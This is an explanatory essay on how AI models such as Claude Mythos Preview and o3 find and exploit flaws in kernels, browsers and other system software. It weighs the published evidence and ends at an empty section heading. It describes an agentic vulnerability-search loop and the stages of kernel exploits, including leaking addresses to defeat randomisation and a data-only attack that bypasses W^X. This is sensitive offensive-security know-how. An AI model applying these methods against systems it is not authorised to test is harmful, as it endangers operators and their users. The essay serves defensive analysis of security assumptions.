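# How AI-driven vulnerability discovery affects the security assumptions of system software

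## What system software is trusted to do, and on what assumptions

System software is what other programs run on and depend on. It includes the kernel at the core of an operating system, the hypervisor that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones, the drivers that operate devices and, for AI agents, the tools and sandboxes that run them. All of it almost certainly contains flaws that nobody has found. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies have relied on it anyway, because such flaws were hard to find and exploit, and were usually fixed in time. Those assumptions are now in question. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that an AI model from their own company, Anthropic, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system when a user directed it to.

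### Which layer can override which

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who has worked on the Linux kernel's security team since 2005, draws a computer as three stacked boxes in *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, the slides of a 2026 talk. Hardware is at the bottom, the kernel is in the middle, and applications are on top. Cloud computing and AI agents add a few boxes, but each layer can still override those above it and has little defence against those below.

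| Layer, from the top | What it is | What it can override |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | A language model plus the program that carries out its commands | Whatever its account may touch |
| Applications | Browsers, databases, web servers | Their own data |
| Containers | Groups of applications, each group with a private view of the system | Their own contents |
| Kernel, with its drivers | The program that shares out memory, files and devices | Every container, application and agent on its machine |
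| Hypervisor | The program that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine | Every kernel above it |
| Hardware | Processor, memory, devices | Everything |

The processor enforces the separation between the kernel and applications. Kernel code runs in a privileged mode that lets it read and change all of the machine's memory. Applications run in a restricted mode and must make a system call to the kernel to access a file, a device or another program. Most drivers run in the same privileged mode as the kernel, so a bug in the driver for a rarely used network card can give an attacker as much access as a bug in the kernel's core. Each virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, and the hypervisor, one level below, controls which memory and devices that kernel can access.

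A container is a group of ordinary programs to which the kernel gives a private set of files and a private list of running programs. Unlike a virtual machine, it has no kernel of its own. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* that a container's image holds only the application's own executables and libraries, while the host's kernel supplies the rest. A hundred containers on one server therefore share one kernel, and a single flaw in it can give an attacker access to all of them. An AI agent usually depends even more on the layers beneath it. A language model writes commands and an ordinary application executes them, so an operator who wants to confine the agent has to use those layers.

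A protection in an upper layer works only as long as everything below it works correctly. A password manager may encrypt its file flawlessly, but it has to decrypt the passwords into memory for use, and an attacker who controls the kernel can read them there without breaking the encryption. Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency made the general argument in *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998). They rejected the belief that applications could provide adequate security on top of the mechanisms in mainstream operating systems, and used an older phrase, a "fortress built upon sand", to describe any effort that ignored the operating system.

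*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, describes fairly modest protections. The developers promise that users can keep their files, memory and communications from other ordinary users of the same machine, and that a user without special permissions can't alter the kernel, acquire new powers or bring the system down. They assume that the hardware meets its specification. Where it doesn't, as with processors that leak data through features meant to speed them up, the developers add workarounds to make attacks harder, but state that these are no guarantee.

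### The vocabulary of flaws

A vulnerability is a defect that lets someone do what the system's security rules forbid. One example is Dirty COW, a flaw that Linux developers fixed in 2016. When a program asks for a private copy of a file that it may read but not change, the kernel delays the copying until the program first writes to it. For nine years, if two operations overlapped at the wrong moment, that write could go to the original file instead. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability. The exploits for Dirty COW deliberately triggered this timing error to overwrite files that only an administrator should be able to change. Anyone with an ordinary account on the machine could then take full control of it, or become "root" in Unix terms, which is called local privilege escalation.

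A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about. Dirty COW was a zero-day that somebody was already using in attacks. An n-day is a flaw that is public but still unpatched on some machines. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 spread through an n-day in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

Remote code execution lets an attacker run code on a machine over the network without having an account on it. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek (2026) recalls a case from about a dozen years ago in Rails, a framework for web applications. Rails accepted request parameters in a format called YAML. The code that read YAML would create any software object the request named, and creating certain objects led to running the attacker's code. All three details had been there for a long time before someone put them together.

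Many of the worst flaws are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the region meant for it. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let a client send a short message, claim that it was long, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including keys. Most system software is written in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to check for such errors. Rust makes the checks automatic in most code. In December 2025, the kernel team assigned its first CVE for a flaw in Rust code. In a message that LWN's *Quotes of the week* reprinted, Kroah-Hartman said the flaw could only crash the machine. The team assigned 159 CVEs for fixes in the C code the same day, but C makes up nearly all of the kernel, so comparing the counts overstates Rust's advantage.

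A CVE is the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability (Dirty COW is CVE-2016-5195). A count of CVEs measures disclosure and is a poor guide to how much danger a system is in. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that, because of the kernel's position in the system, "almost any bug might be exploitable", and that when a developer fixes a bug it is often unclear whether an attacker could have used it. The kernel's CVE team therefore assigns a CVE to every fix that might affect security, which in 2025 came to about 100 a week, by Kroah-Hartman's figure. Most of these are irrelevant to any one machine, because it uses only a small part of the kernel's source.

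A mitigation makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Address randomisation, for instance, loads the kernel's code at a different place in memory each time the machine starts, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address will probably crash the machine instead of taking it over.

Developers have long had two kinds of automatic tool for finding flaws. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Carlini and colleagues give the example of FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested with millions of generated video files. Static analysis means examining the code without running it. For example, the Linux developers' checker Sparse flags places where kernel code uses an address from an application as if it were the kernel's own.

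### Security as a matter of cost

No mainstream kernel ever came with a claim that it was free of flaws. *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Nurpmeso, 2026) quotes a July 2026 exchange on the oss-security mailing list. One contributor wrote that anyone whose kernel must never need an update should avoid Linux, the BSD systems, macOS, iOS and Windows and get a formally proved kernel, meaning one with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Peter Gutmann called that the textbook answer and thought that, in practice, a minimal system with nothing in it to attack would do. John Haxby replied to Gutmann that even a proved kernel would leave bugs somewhere in the applications above it.

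Kroah-Hartman's 2026 slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, quote the security researcher Thomas Dullien: "Software was never designed for perfect security". *You don’t have to be faster than the bear*, an older Microsoft blog post, defends that choice as ordinary engineering, arguing that nobody tries to build an aircraft that cannot possibly crash, only one that very seldom does. The comparison is fair up to a point, but attackers, unlike bad weather, search for weak spots, and their attacks can get cheaper. A number of flaws that was tolerable when attacks cost more may then become intolerable.

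Linux developers consider the cost of an attack when deciding what counts as a vulnerability. Their threat model, in the Linux kernel documentation, excludes attacks whose cost exceeds the possible gain by orders of magnitude, such as building a complete keyboard emulator to recover seven bytes of leftover memory. It also excludes attacks that need billions of attempts, which ordinary monitoring would detect long before they succeeded. Both exclusions seem sensible, but whether an attack falls under the first depends on what the attacker's labour costs.

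### The five assumptions

Five assumptions carry most of this trust, and everyday practices depend on each of them.

The search assumption is that flaws left in well-tested code take scarce experts a long time to find. Ptacek, who found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for 15 years, says that experts had to learn how font libraries arrange data in memory to break browsers. The subject interested them only because browsers process fonts from untrusted sources. Browsers were valuable enough to justify the effort, but printers and routers mostly weren't. Ptacek thinks that this "scarcity of elite attention" protected them alongside any real countermeasures. Regional banks and hospital chains keep such equipment in service even where someone has to drive out and press a button to patch it. A ransomware gang might occasionally get in, but the best attackers had better targets, and companies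 accepted the remaining risk.

The exploitation assumption is that turning a flaw into a working exploit, past the mitigations, takes rare skill. An attacker who can corrupt memory may need a second flaw to learn where anything is, and a third to get out of a browser's sandbox. Administrators depend on this assumption when they patch flaws that already have a working exploit first and let the rest wait. The kernel's own security team sorts reports in a similar way. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* reserves the team's private list for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit, and doesn't count an issue that nobody can reproduce as a security bug. This is in some tension with the CVE team's view that exploitability is often not evident at the time of the fix. The security team's rule limits the demands on a few people's time, while the CVE team's is meant to inform everyone who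 runs Linux. But the security team's rule is safe only if attackers mostly fail to exploit the flaws that look unusable.

People who find a flaw commonly report it privately so that developers can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, rests on the secrecy assumption, which is that a flaw one party has found will stay unknown to others for long enough. The period of secrecy varies. Linux developers will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow for testing and large rollouts. Under an earlier version of the rules in the Linux kernel documentation, developers could share fixes for privilege escalations with a private list of Linux distributors, who would then have a corrected kernel ready on the day of disclosure. Carlini and colleagues wait up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before they publish the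 details. An embargo protects users only if attackers would otherwise have learned of the flaw from the announcement. Valsorda (2026) considers this the premise of coordinated disclosure and no longer believes it.

The isolation assumption is that when one security boundary fails, the next one holds. The clearest case is renting out virtual machines on shared hardware. Carlini and colleagues note that nearly everything in the public cloud runs this way. Providers must presume that customers are hostile to one another, and they rely on the hypervisor to keep them apart. A customer who gains full control of the kernel in a rented machine should still be unable to reach other customers' machines.

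Layered defences offer less protection when an attacker can make many attempts. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of three boundaries, and the boundaries fail independently. With one attempt at each, the attacker gets through all three one time in a thousand. With fifty independent attempts at each, the chance is about 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a boundary without a usable flaw resists the fiftieth as well as the first. Still, a good part of the protection in the first figure came from the effort each attempt takes. The boundaries may not be independent of each other either. A container and the user accounts inside it look like two lines of defence, but the same kernel enforces both. Practitioners disagree about how much this matters. Ptacek argues that to an AI agent, a stack of sandboxes, kernels and hypervisors is "an iterated version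 of the same problem". A friend of his at a large vendor expected hardened memory allocators, sandboxes and virtualisation to keep exploits difficult even after flaws become easy to find.

The last assumption is that most machines receive the fix for a flaw before attacks on it become common. Microsoft releases most of its fixes once a month, and many companies patch on the same schedule. Kroah-Hartman puts the mean time to exploit at 63 days in 2018 and 32 days in 2020, without giving a source. By those averages, a company that patched every month was usually in time, though some attacks came in the first week. Kernel developers leave installing fixes to administrators. They advise taking every released change, whether or not it has a CVE, and they exclude outdated kernels from the threat model. Phones and laptops mostly update themselves, but cheap home routers often don't because, as Haxby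 observed in the exchange that Nurpmeso quotes, the infrastructure for automatic updates costs too much for such products.

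## How AI systems find flaws in source code and binaries

The search assumption depends on how much expert reading it takes to find a flaw. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan measured how much of that reading a language model could do. He had already found a use-after-free error by hand in ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel. In this kind of flaw, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, when the memory may hold something else.

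Heelan tested whether AI models could find the flaw he had discovered. He gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of the server's code, told it to look for use-after-free errors, and repeated the request 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and reported a false one in 28. (These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

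Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines at once. It found the known flaw in only one run out of 100, but among the other reports he found a flaw he hadn't known about. Two connections to the server can share one session, and when one logged off, the kernel released the record of the session's user even if the other connection was still using it. From that report, he also realised that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, for much the same reason.

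Heelan estimated a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50, so an expert still has to sort through about fifty bad reports to find a good one. He had given o3 only text to read and no way to run the program, so it couldn't do any of the sorting itself.

### The search loop

By April 2026 Anthropic's researchers had a setup in which the model tests its own ideas. They used it with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, they put a program and its source code in a container with no connection to the Internet. There they start the model inside Claude Code, a tool that lets it read files and run commands. The instruction is a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The search then goes like this:

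1. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that processes raw data from the Internet or handles logins gets a 5.
2. The researchers start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest ranks. Without this division, hundreds of agents might all find the same flaw.
3. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong.
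4. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding debugging code where that helps, and repeats the process as necessary.
5. It finishes either with a statement that it found nothing or with a report that includes an input to trigger the flaw and steps to reproduce it.
6. Another agent receives the report and has to judge whether the flaw is "real and interesting". This removes bugs that are genuine but would affect one user in a million.

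These steps are fairly simple. The ranking focuses effort on the places where an attacker's data enters the program, and running the program automates much of the sorting that Heelan had to do by hand. Human specialists check the most severe findings before Anthropic reports them to developers.

An even simpler method seems to work. Kroah-Hartman's slides on the kernel's security process show a single command that tells a model it is playing in a hacking competition and asks it to find the most serious flaw it can. The slides also describe a case study that ran 11 sessions at a time against 200 targets over three days and produced 108 verified critical findings for $10,000, or about $93 each. The tester is identified only as "someone" and the targets aren't named, so it's hard to know how much "verified" and "critical" mean.

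### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security, so its code is a good test of the search assumption. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues had found by April was in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol most Internet traffic uses to make sure data arrives complete.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges those that have arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added selective acknowledgement, which lets the receiver report separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender's kernel keeps a list of the gaps, or holes, which in this case is just bytes 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the kernel goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any holes that the acknowledgement covers. If the acknowledgement reveals a new hole further on, the kernel adds it to the end of the list.

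Before doing this, the kernel checked that the end of the acknowledged range was among the bytes currently in transit, but it didn't check the start. The omission is normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The flaw becomes dangerous if one acknowledgement both deletes the only hole in the list and adds a new one. The acknowledged range must start at or before the start of the hole to delete it, but after the highest byte acknowledged so far to add a new one. That byte is beyond the hole, so no starting number should meet both conditions.

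But TCP's numbers have only 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion they start again from zero. OpenBSD therefore compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. A smaller set of numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose they run from 0 to 15, and that the result of a subtraction can only be between −8 and 7, so that a difference of 8 wraps round to −8. Let the hole start at byte 2 and the highest acknowledged byte be 6. Now an acknowledgement arrives for a range that starts at 10:

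- 10 − 2 = 8, which wraps round to −8. The result is negative, so the kernel treats 10 as coming before 2 and deletes the hole.
- 6 − 10 = −4. This is negative too, so the kernel treats 6 as coming before 10 and adds a new hole.

With 32-bit numbers, the same thing happens when the start is about 2³¹ (2.1 billion) away from the real data. Genuine traffic never gets near that distance, but the missing check let an attacker choose such a start. The kernel then deleted the only hole, tried to attach the new one to the now-empty list, wrote to an invalid address and crashed. Anyone who could get an OpenBSD machine to respond over TCP could crash it repeatedly.

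The flaw probably lasted 27 years because each of its parts looks safe. A reviewer who noticed the missing check would have had good reason to ignore it, and the comparison method works for all the numbers that real connections produce. To find the flaw, someone had to consider the missing check and the comparison method together and ask what a hostile sender could do.

Carlini and colleagues ran their setup on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The most critical flaw they found came from a run that cost under $50, and they also reported several dozen other findings. They warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so anyone looking for the flaw would have had to pay for the failed runs too. Even spending $20,000 again might not find it. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance, another thousand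 runs would miss the flaw 37% of the time.

The $20,000 also paid for the other findings. If there were 40 of them, the average was about $500 each, before the cost of having people check them. The work also no longer has to wait for an expert, which matters more for the search assumption than the price does. A company can run a hundred more agents for a week when it couldn't hire that many more OpenBSD specialists.

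### What older tools miss

A bug in the video library FFmpeg shows what fuzzing can miss. An H.264 video frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table's entries can't go above 65,535, and FFmpeg used that value to mean "no slice yet". The counter that numbers the slices had no such limit, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice would have the same number as the marker. FFmpeg would then treat a nonexistent neighbouring block as part of that slice and write outside the memory allocated for the picture.

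The mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the code made it a vulnerability. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, and random changes to a video file have almost no chance of producing a valid frame with 65,536 slices. An agent that reads the code can work out from the mismatched sizes that such a frame would cause trouble, and then build one. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, since it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit. Their several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000, also found several important flaws.

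Static analysis can find a flaw without an input that triggers it, but it finds only what its rules describe. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, and his project has used both conventional analysers and AI tools. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools can detect when code doesn't do what its comment says. They can use knowledge of network protocols and other people's libraries to find places where curl breaks a specification or misuses a library. They can also check code for platforms on which the project can't run its other analysers. But he hasn't seen them find a new kind of flaw, only more examples of familiar kinds.

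A fuzzer can still try millions of inputs in the time a model takes to read one file. In the search loop, the agent combines the two approaches by reading the code to choose a promising input and then running the program on it, as a fuzzer would, to see if the input does any harm.

### Why memory errors are easier to confirm than logic flaws

The loop works best when software can check the answer. For memory-safety errors, a sanitizer does this with extra checks that a compiler builds into a program. If the program touches memory that it shouldn't, the sanitizer stops it and records where the error happened. An agent may report a flaw that doesn't exist, but the sanitizer reports a crash only if the error occurs when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues had no false positives in FFmpeg for this reason. All 112 flaws that they found in the Firefox browser with an earlier model, Claude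 Opus 4.6, were real.

Sanitizers suit system software because much of it is written in C and C++. Mythos Preview found a memory-safety error even in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. A sanitizer confirms that an error happened, but not that an attacker could exploit it, as the FFmpeg flaw shows.

A logic flaw is a gap between what the code does and what its security rules require. Suppose a login function has a bypass that lets people in without a password. Using the bypass doesn't crash the program or make it touch forbidden memory, so a sanitizer has nothing to detect, and a fuzzer could trigger the bypass without recording anything unusual. Finding the flaw requires knowing that the function is meant to keep unauthorized users out.

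Mythos Preview can often infer such purposes from the code. Carlini and colleagues report that it found login bypasses in web applications, and errors in cryptography libraries that would let attackers forge certificates or decrypt messages. It also found that the Linux kernel deliberately gave ordinary programs one of its own memory addresses, which defeats address randomisation. But the researchers concede that their near-perfect check does not work for flaws like these. Someone has to decide what the code was supposed to do, and the developers may disagree with the model's interpretation.

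### Programs without source code

Software companies often distribute only the binary, the machine code that a compiler produces, with the names of functions and variables removed. Working out what such a file does, known as reverse engineering, used to take specialists a long time, which gave closed-source software some extra protection against anyone looking for flaws.

Carlini and colleagues deal with this by adding one stage to the loop, in which Mythos Preview reconstructs plausible source code from the binary. They then give an agent both versions and ask it to look for flaws in the reconstruction and check them against the binary. The reconstruction is a guess, so a flaw in it may not exist in the real program. The researchers run this several times for each program, offline and within the vendor's rules for outside testers.

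They report finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way, including some that could crash servers remotely and others in smartphone firmware that gave full control of the phone. None had a public patch in April, so outsiders couldn't judge them. For a few, the researchers published a cryptographic hash of their report, a short fingerprint that will let anyone confirm, once the report is released, that they had written it by April and haven't changed it since. The hash can't show whether the flaw was real or as serious as they thought, so the evidence for closed-source software is weaker than for OpenBSD or FFmpeg.

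### How often the reports are right

In April, Carlini and colleagues had security contractors review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The researchers wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, they would have over a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

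In a May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that its model had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Based on these results, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be high or critical.

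Critics are right that the headline counts overstate severity. By Anthropic's own figures, more than a third of the sampled flaws didn't merit their ratings. This larger sample is also a better guide than April's, and its test was in one way easier to pass, since a flaw that the model rated critical and reviewers rated high still counted as confirmed. Even so, 3,900 serious flaws would still be a very large number.

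The security company VulnCheck also doubts the rate of real findings, which Anthropic had by then put at 91.4%. Five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed findings across 113 projects, and a larger number that were either withdrawn or duplicates. These counts are a reason for caution, but they don't contradict the 91.4%. A duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported earlier, and the number of fixes depends on how much time developers have. Withdrawn findings are more worrying, but the comparison doesn't separate them from duplicates.

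Kroah-Hartman claims in his slides that even the best models are "still wrong ¼ the time", but he doesn't define a sample. In August, Kroah-Hartman (2026) called language models very good at finding suspected security issues in the kernel, but said that a third or more of their results were wrong or harmful. According to Linux Pro Magazine, the occasion was his decision to reject nearly all AI-generated patches to an area of the kernel where new developers learn the work. The word "harmful" suggests that he was counting bad fixes as well as false reports, since a false report wastes time but doesn't break anything.

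His estimates and Anthropic's are compatible because he was describing what various models produce in general, while Anthropic was counting one model's most serious findings after another agent had filtered them. None of these figures shows how many flaws the models miss. Measuring that would require testing them on a program whose flaws are all known.

Results can be much worse on a well-tested program. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among those.

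The way the model worked on curl may explain some of the difference. It found no memory-safety flaws, so a sanitizer couldn't have settled any of the five cases. According to the report, the model checked each finding by rereading the source code, and a second reading can repeat the mistakes of the first. Deciding what counts as a vulnerability in curl also requires knowing something about what the project promises its users.

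### When maintainers began to receive valid reports

Reports from outsiders using AI improved abruptly in early 2026. In an earlier post, Kroah-Hartman had estimated that the kernel's security team got about one made-up AI report a week, which he thought was not bad compared with other projects. The problem was much worse for curl, which received so many worthless AI reports that on 1 February 2026 it ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws.

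By April, Kroah-Hartman had told an interviewer that "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Open-source projects were now getting AI-made reports that were good and real. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change at curl to March. Reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. The share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15 to 16%, its level in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. In an informal poll by Stenberg, developers from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Git, reported the same trend.

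About five in six reports to curl still didn't describe a vulnerability, although more of them than before described some kind of bug. But if the share of valid reports is about the same as in 2024 and the number of reports has roughly quadrupled, the number of confirmed flaws has also roughly quadrupled. The kernel's developers have a similar problem with reports that are true but not urgent. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to the kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) wrote in May that automated tools were increasing the number of security reports, and that most of these should have been reported as regular bugs.

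### Whether it takes a restricted model

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models. He blames the press for repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically and the company for asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Carlini and colleagues had admitted in April that their claims were hard to verify. They explained that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and that publishing the details would help attackers.

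Stenberg's experience partly supports Schneier. Before curl's developers received the Mythos report, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than these tools did, and concluded that the excitement about it was "primarily marketing". As he points out, though, the earlier tools had the easier bugs to find, and curl is only one program.

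Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and two older Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects that fuzzers already test. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes of the two mildest grades, while each older model produced between 250 and 275. This is better evidence than curl's in that all three models got the same code, but Anthropic ran the test itself and didn't include other companies' models. The test also counted only crashes, so it leaves out logic flaws.

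The change that maintainers noticed doesn't seem to have depended on the restricted model. Valid reports were already arriving in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and most of the senders presumably used tools that anyone could buy. Stenberg thinks that anyone with time and a willingness to experiment can now find security problems, and that projects that don't scan their own code are leaving flaws for attackers to find. If he and Schneier are right, the search assumption is weaker than Anthropic's announcement implied, because restricting access to one model does little to stop attackers from finding flaws with other tools.

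## How a flaw is turned into a working exploit

The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over, and many memory errors at first seem to allow only a crash. The exploitation assumption is that turning a crash into control takes rare skill. An attacker has to get through several stages, and mitigations obstruct most of them.

### From a crash to control

A crash shows only that a program accessed memory it shouldn't have. To exploit the error, an attacker has to control some part of it, such as which address the program accesses or what it writes there. Bug reports can understate how much control an attacker has. In November 2024, a fuzzer reported that the Linux kernel's firewall code could read outside the memory meant for it. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the tool that detected the error flags only the first bad access, so the report left out the kernel's subsequent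 write to the same place.

| Stage | What the attacker gains | Mitigation in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Limited read or write | Some control over which memory the program touches | Stack canaries; allocators that keep different kinds of data apart |
| Leak | The addresses of code and data | Address randomisation; checks on what the kernel copies out to applications |
| Redirected control flow | A choice of which code runs next | Memory that is either writable or executable, never both |
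| Gain in privilege | The rights of another user, or of root | Sandboxes that leave a captured program with few rights |

A stack canary is a value just beyond a buffer. The program checks it before leaving a function and stops if an overflow has changed it. W^X, the rule that memory can't be both writable and executable, keeps attackers from writing new instructions and then running them, so they usually chain together fragments of code that the program already contains.

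One of the Linux exploits Carlini and colleagues describe goes through all of these stages. Mythos Preview wrote it without help, using two flaws that developers had patched in 2024. The first flaw let a program read a single byte from a network buffer that the kernel had already released. The kernel keeps these buffers in a separate area so that other kinds of data can't replace a released one. The exploit made the kernel release a whole page of that area and reuse it as memory the program could write to. The program could then put a fake buffer there to control which address the byte was read from. By repeating this, it could read memory at any address it chose, one byte at a time.

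A check in hardened kernels kills any program that tries to copy data out of most kernel objects, so most of the useful memory was still unreadable. Mythos Preview found which kinds of memory the check exempts and read only those. One of them contains a pointer into the kernel's code, stored at a fixed address. Reading that pointer revealed where the kernel was in memory, which defeated address randomisation.

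Reading memory doesn't give anyone new rights, so the exploit also needed the second flaw, in the code that decides which network packet to send next. This flaw let the exploit control which function the kernel called. The exploit used it to call the kernel's own function for changing a program's identity, passing in a copy of root's identity. W^X didn't block this because all the code that ran was already part of the kernel.

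The exploit requires a permission that most hardened machines don't give to ordinary users. The flaws were also public, so the model may have had information about them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains its success, because they have seen equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws. They report nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or sometimes four flaws to take over a Linux machine.

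Some exploits skip stages. The firewall flaw let an attacker change individual bits at a certain distance from the kernel's own data. Mythos Preview arranged the memory so that one of those bits recorded whether a program could write to a particular page. Changing that bit gave the program write access to the kernel's shared copy of a file that always runs as root. This kind of attack, which exploit writers call data-only, didn't require knowing a kernel address or redirecting kernel code, so neither address randomisation nor W^X affected it.

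### Barriers and friction

As long as the processor enforces W^X, an attacker cannot make data run as code, however long they try, and has to find another way. Keeping network buffers in their own area only adds steps to an attack, and in the exploit above the model carried them out.

Carlini and colleagues think that language models will weaken the mitigations that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible", because models get through tedious steps quickly when run at scale. They expect hard barriers to remain important.

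Making attempts cheaper and faster should weaken mitigations that lower an exploit's chance of success, but not those that make success impossible, because extra attempts don't help against them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a mitigation cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, so the attacker needs 100 attempts on average instead of 10. If each attempt takes an expert a week, that is nearly two years of work instead of ten weeks, and most attackers would choose another target. If each attempt costs $20 in computing and a hundred can run at once, the mitigation adds $1,800 and hardly any delay.

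The researchers class address randomisation, like W^X, as a hard barrier. This is difficult to reconcile with their own results, in which Mythos Preview repeatedly defeated randomisation. Randomisation works by hiding memory addresses, so a single leak is enough to undo it.

Address randomization still acts partly as a barrier, because an attacker who has no leak must guess the address on the victim's machine, and a wrong guess will probably crash the program. An AI system can test an exploit thousands of times on its own copy of the software, but it can't crash a bank's server thousands of times without anyone noticing. Automation therefore mostly removes the protection that came from work an attacker can do in advance, such as looking for a leak or arranging memory. It is less effective against defenses that force the attacker to guess on the target itself.

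The best evidence that mitigations still worked in April comes from Linux. Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't turn any of them into a remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. All its working Linux exploits were local. An account on the machine probably helps a great deal, since both of the exploits described above used local programs to arrange the kernel's memory and observe the results. However, in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark built from known flaws, AI agents produced some working exploits even with widely used defences switched on.

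### Two model generations on the same flaws

Anthropic compared two models by giving them the same flaws to exploit. The older model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In 29 more attempts it got control of a processor register, a step short of a full exploit. If the number of attempts was about the same, the success rate rose roughly ninetyfold.

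These exploits wouldn't have taken over anyone's computer, because the target was a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the browser's process sandbox or its other layered defences. The researchers write elsewhere that the exploits they discuss ran on fully hardened systems, but that can't apply to this test. The 181 successes count successful attempts, not separate flaws, so they could all come from a few flaws that were easy to exploit. The comparison is good evidence that the newer model is much better at the middle stages of exploitation, but it didn't test whether the model could then get out of the sandbox.

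Carlini and colleagues say they worked with Mythos Preview to combine a browser exploit with a sandbox escape and a local privilege escalation, though the only description of this work is brief. The resulting web page let an attacker write to the kernel of a visitor's operating system.

A broader test used the roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, where Mythos Preview had caused more than twice as many mild crashes as the older models. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to full control over which code runs next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third tier once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached the third and fourth tiers a handful of times and the fifth on ten fully patched targets.

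Ten out of 7,000 is about one in 700, so a single run on well-tested code rarely led to control. But the older models never achieved it, and an attacker can try many times.

Mythos Preview also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file server, with no human help after the first request. The flaw lets anyone on the Internet take full control of the machine. Neither a stack canary nor address randomisation protected the vulnerable code.

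### OpenAI's October run on the Linux kernel

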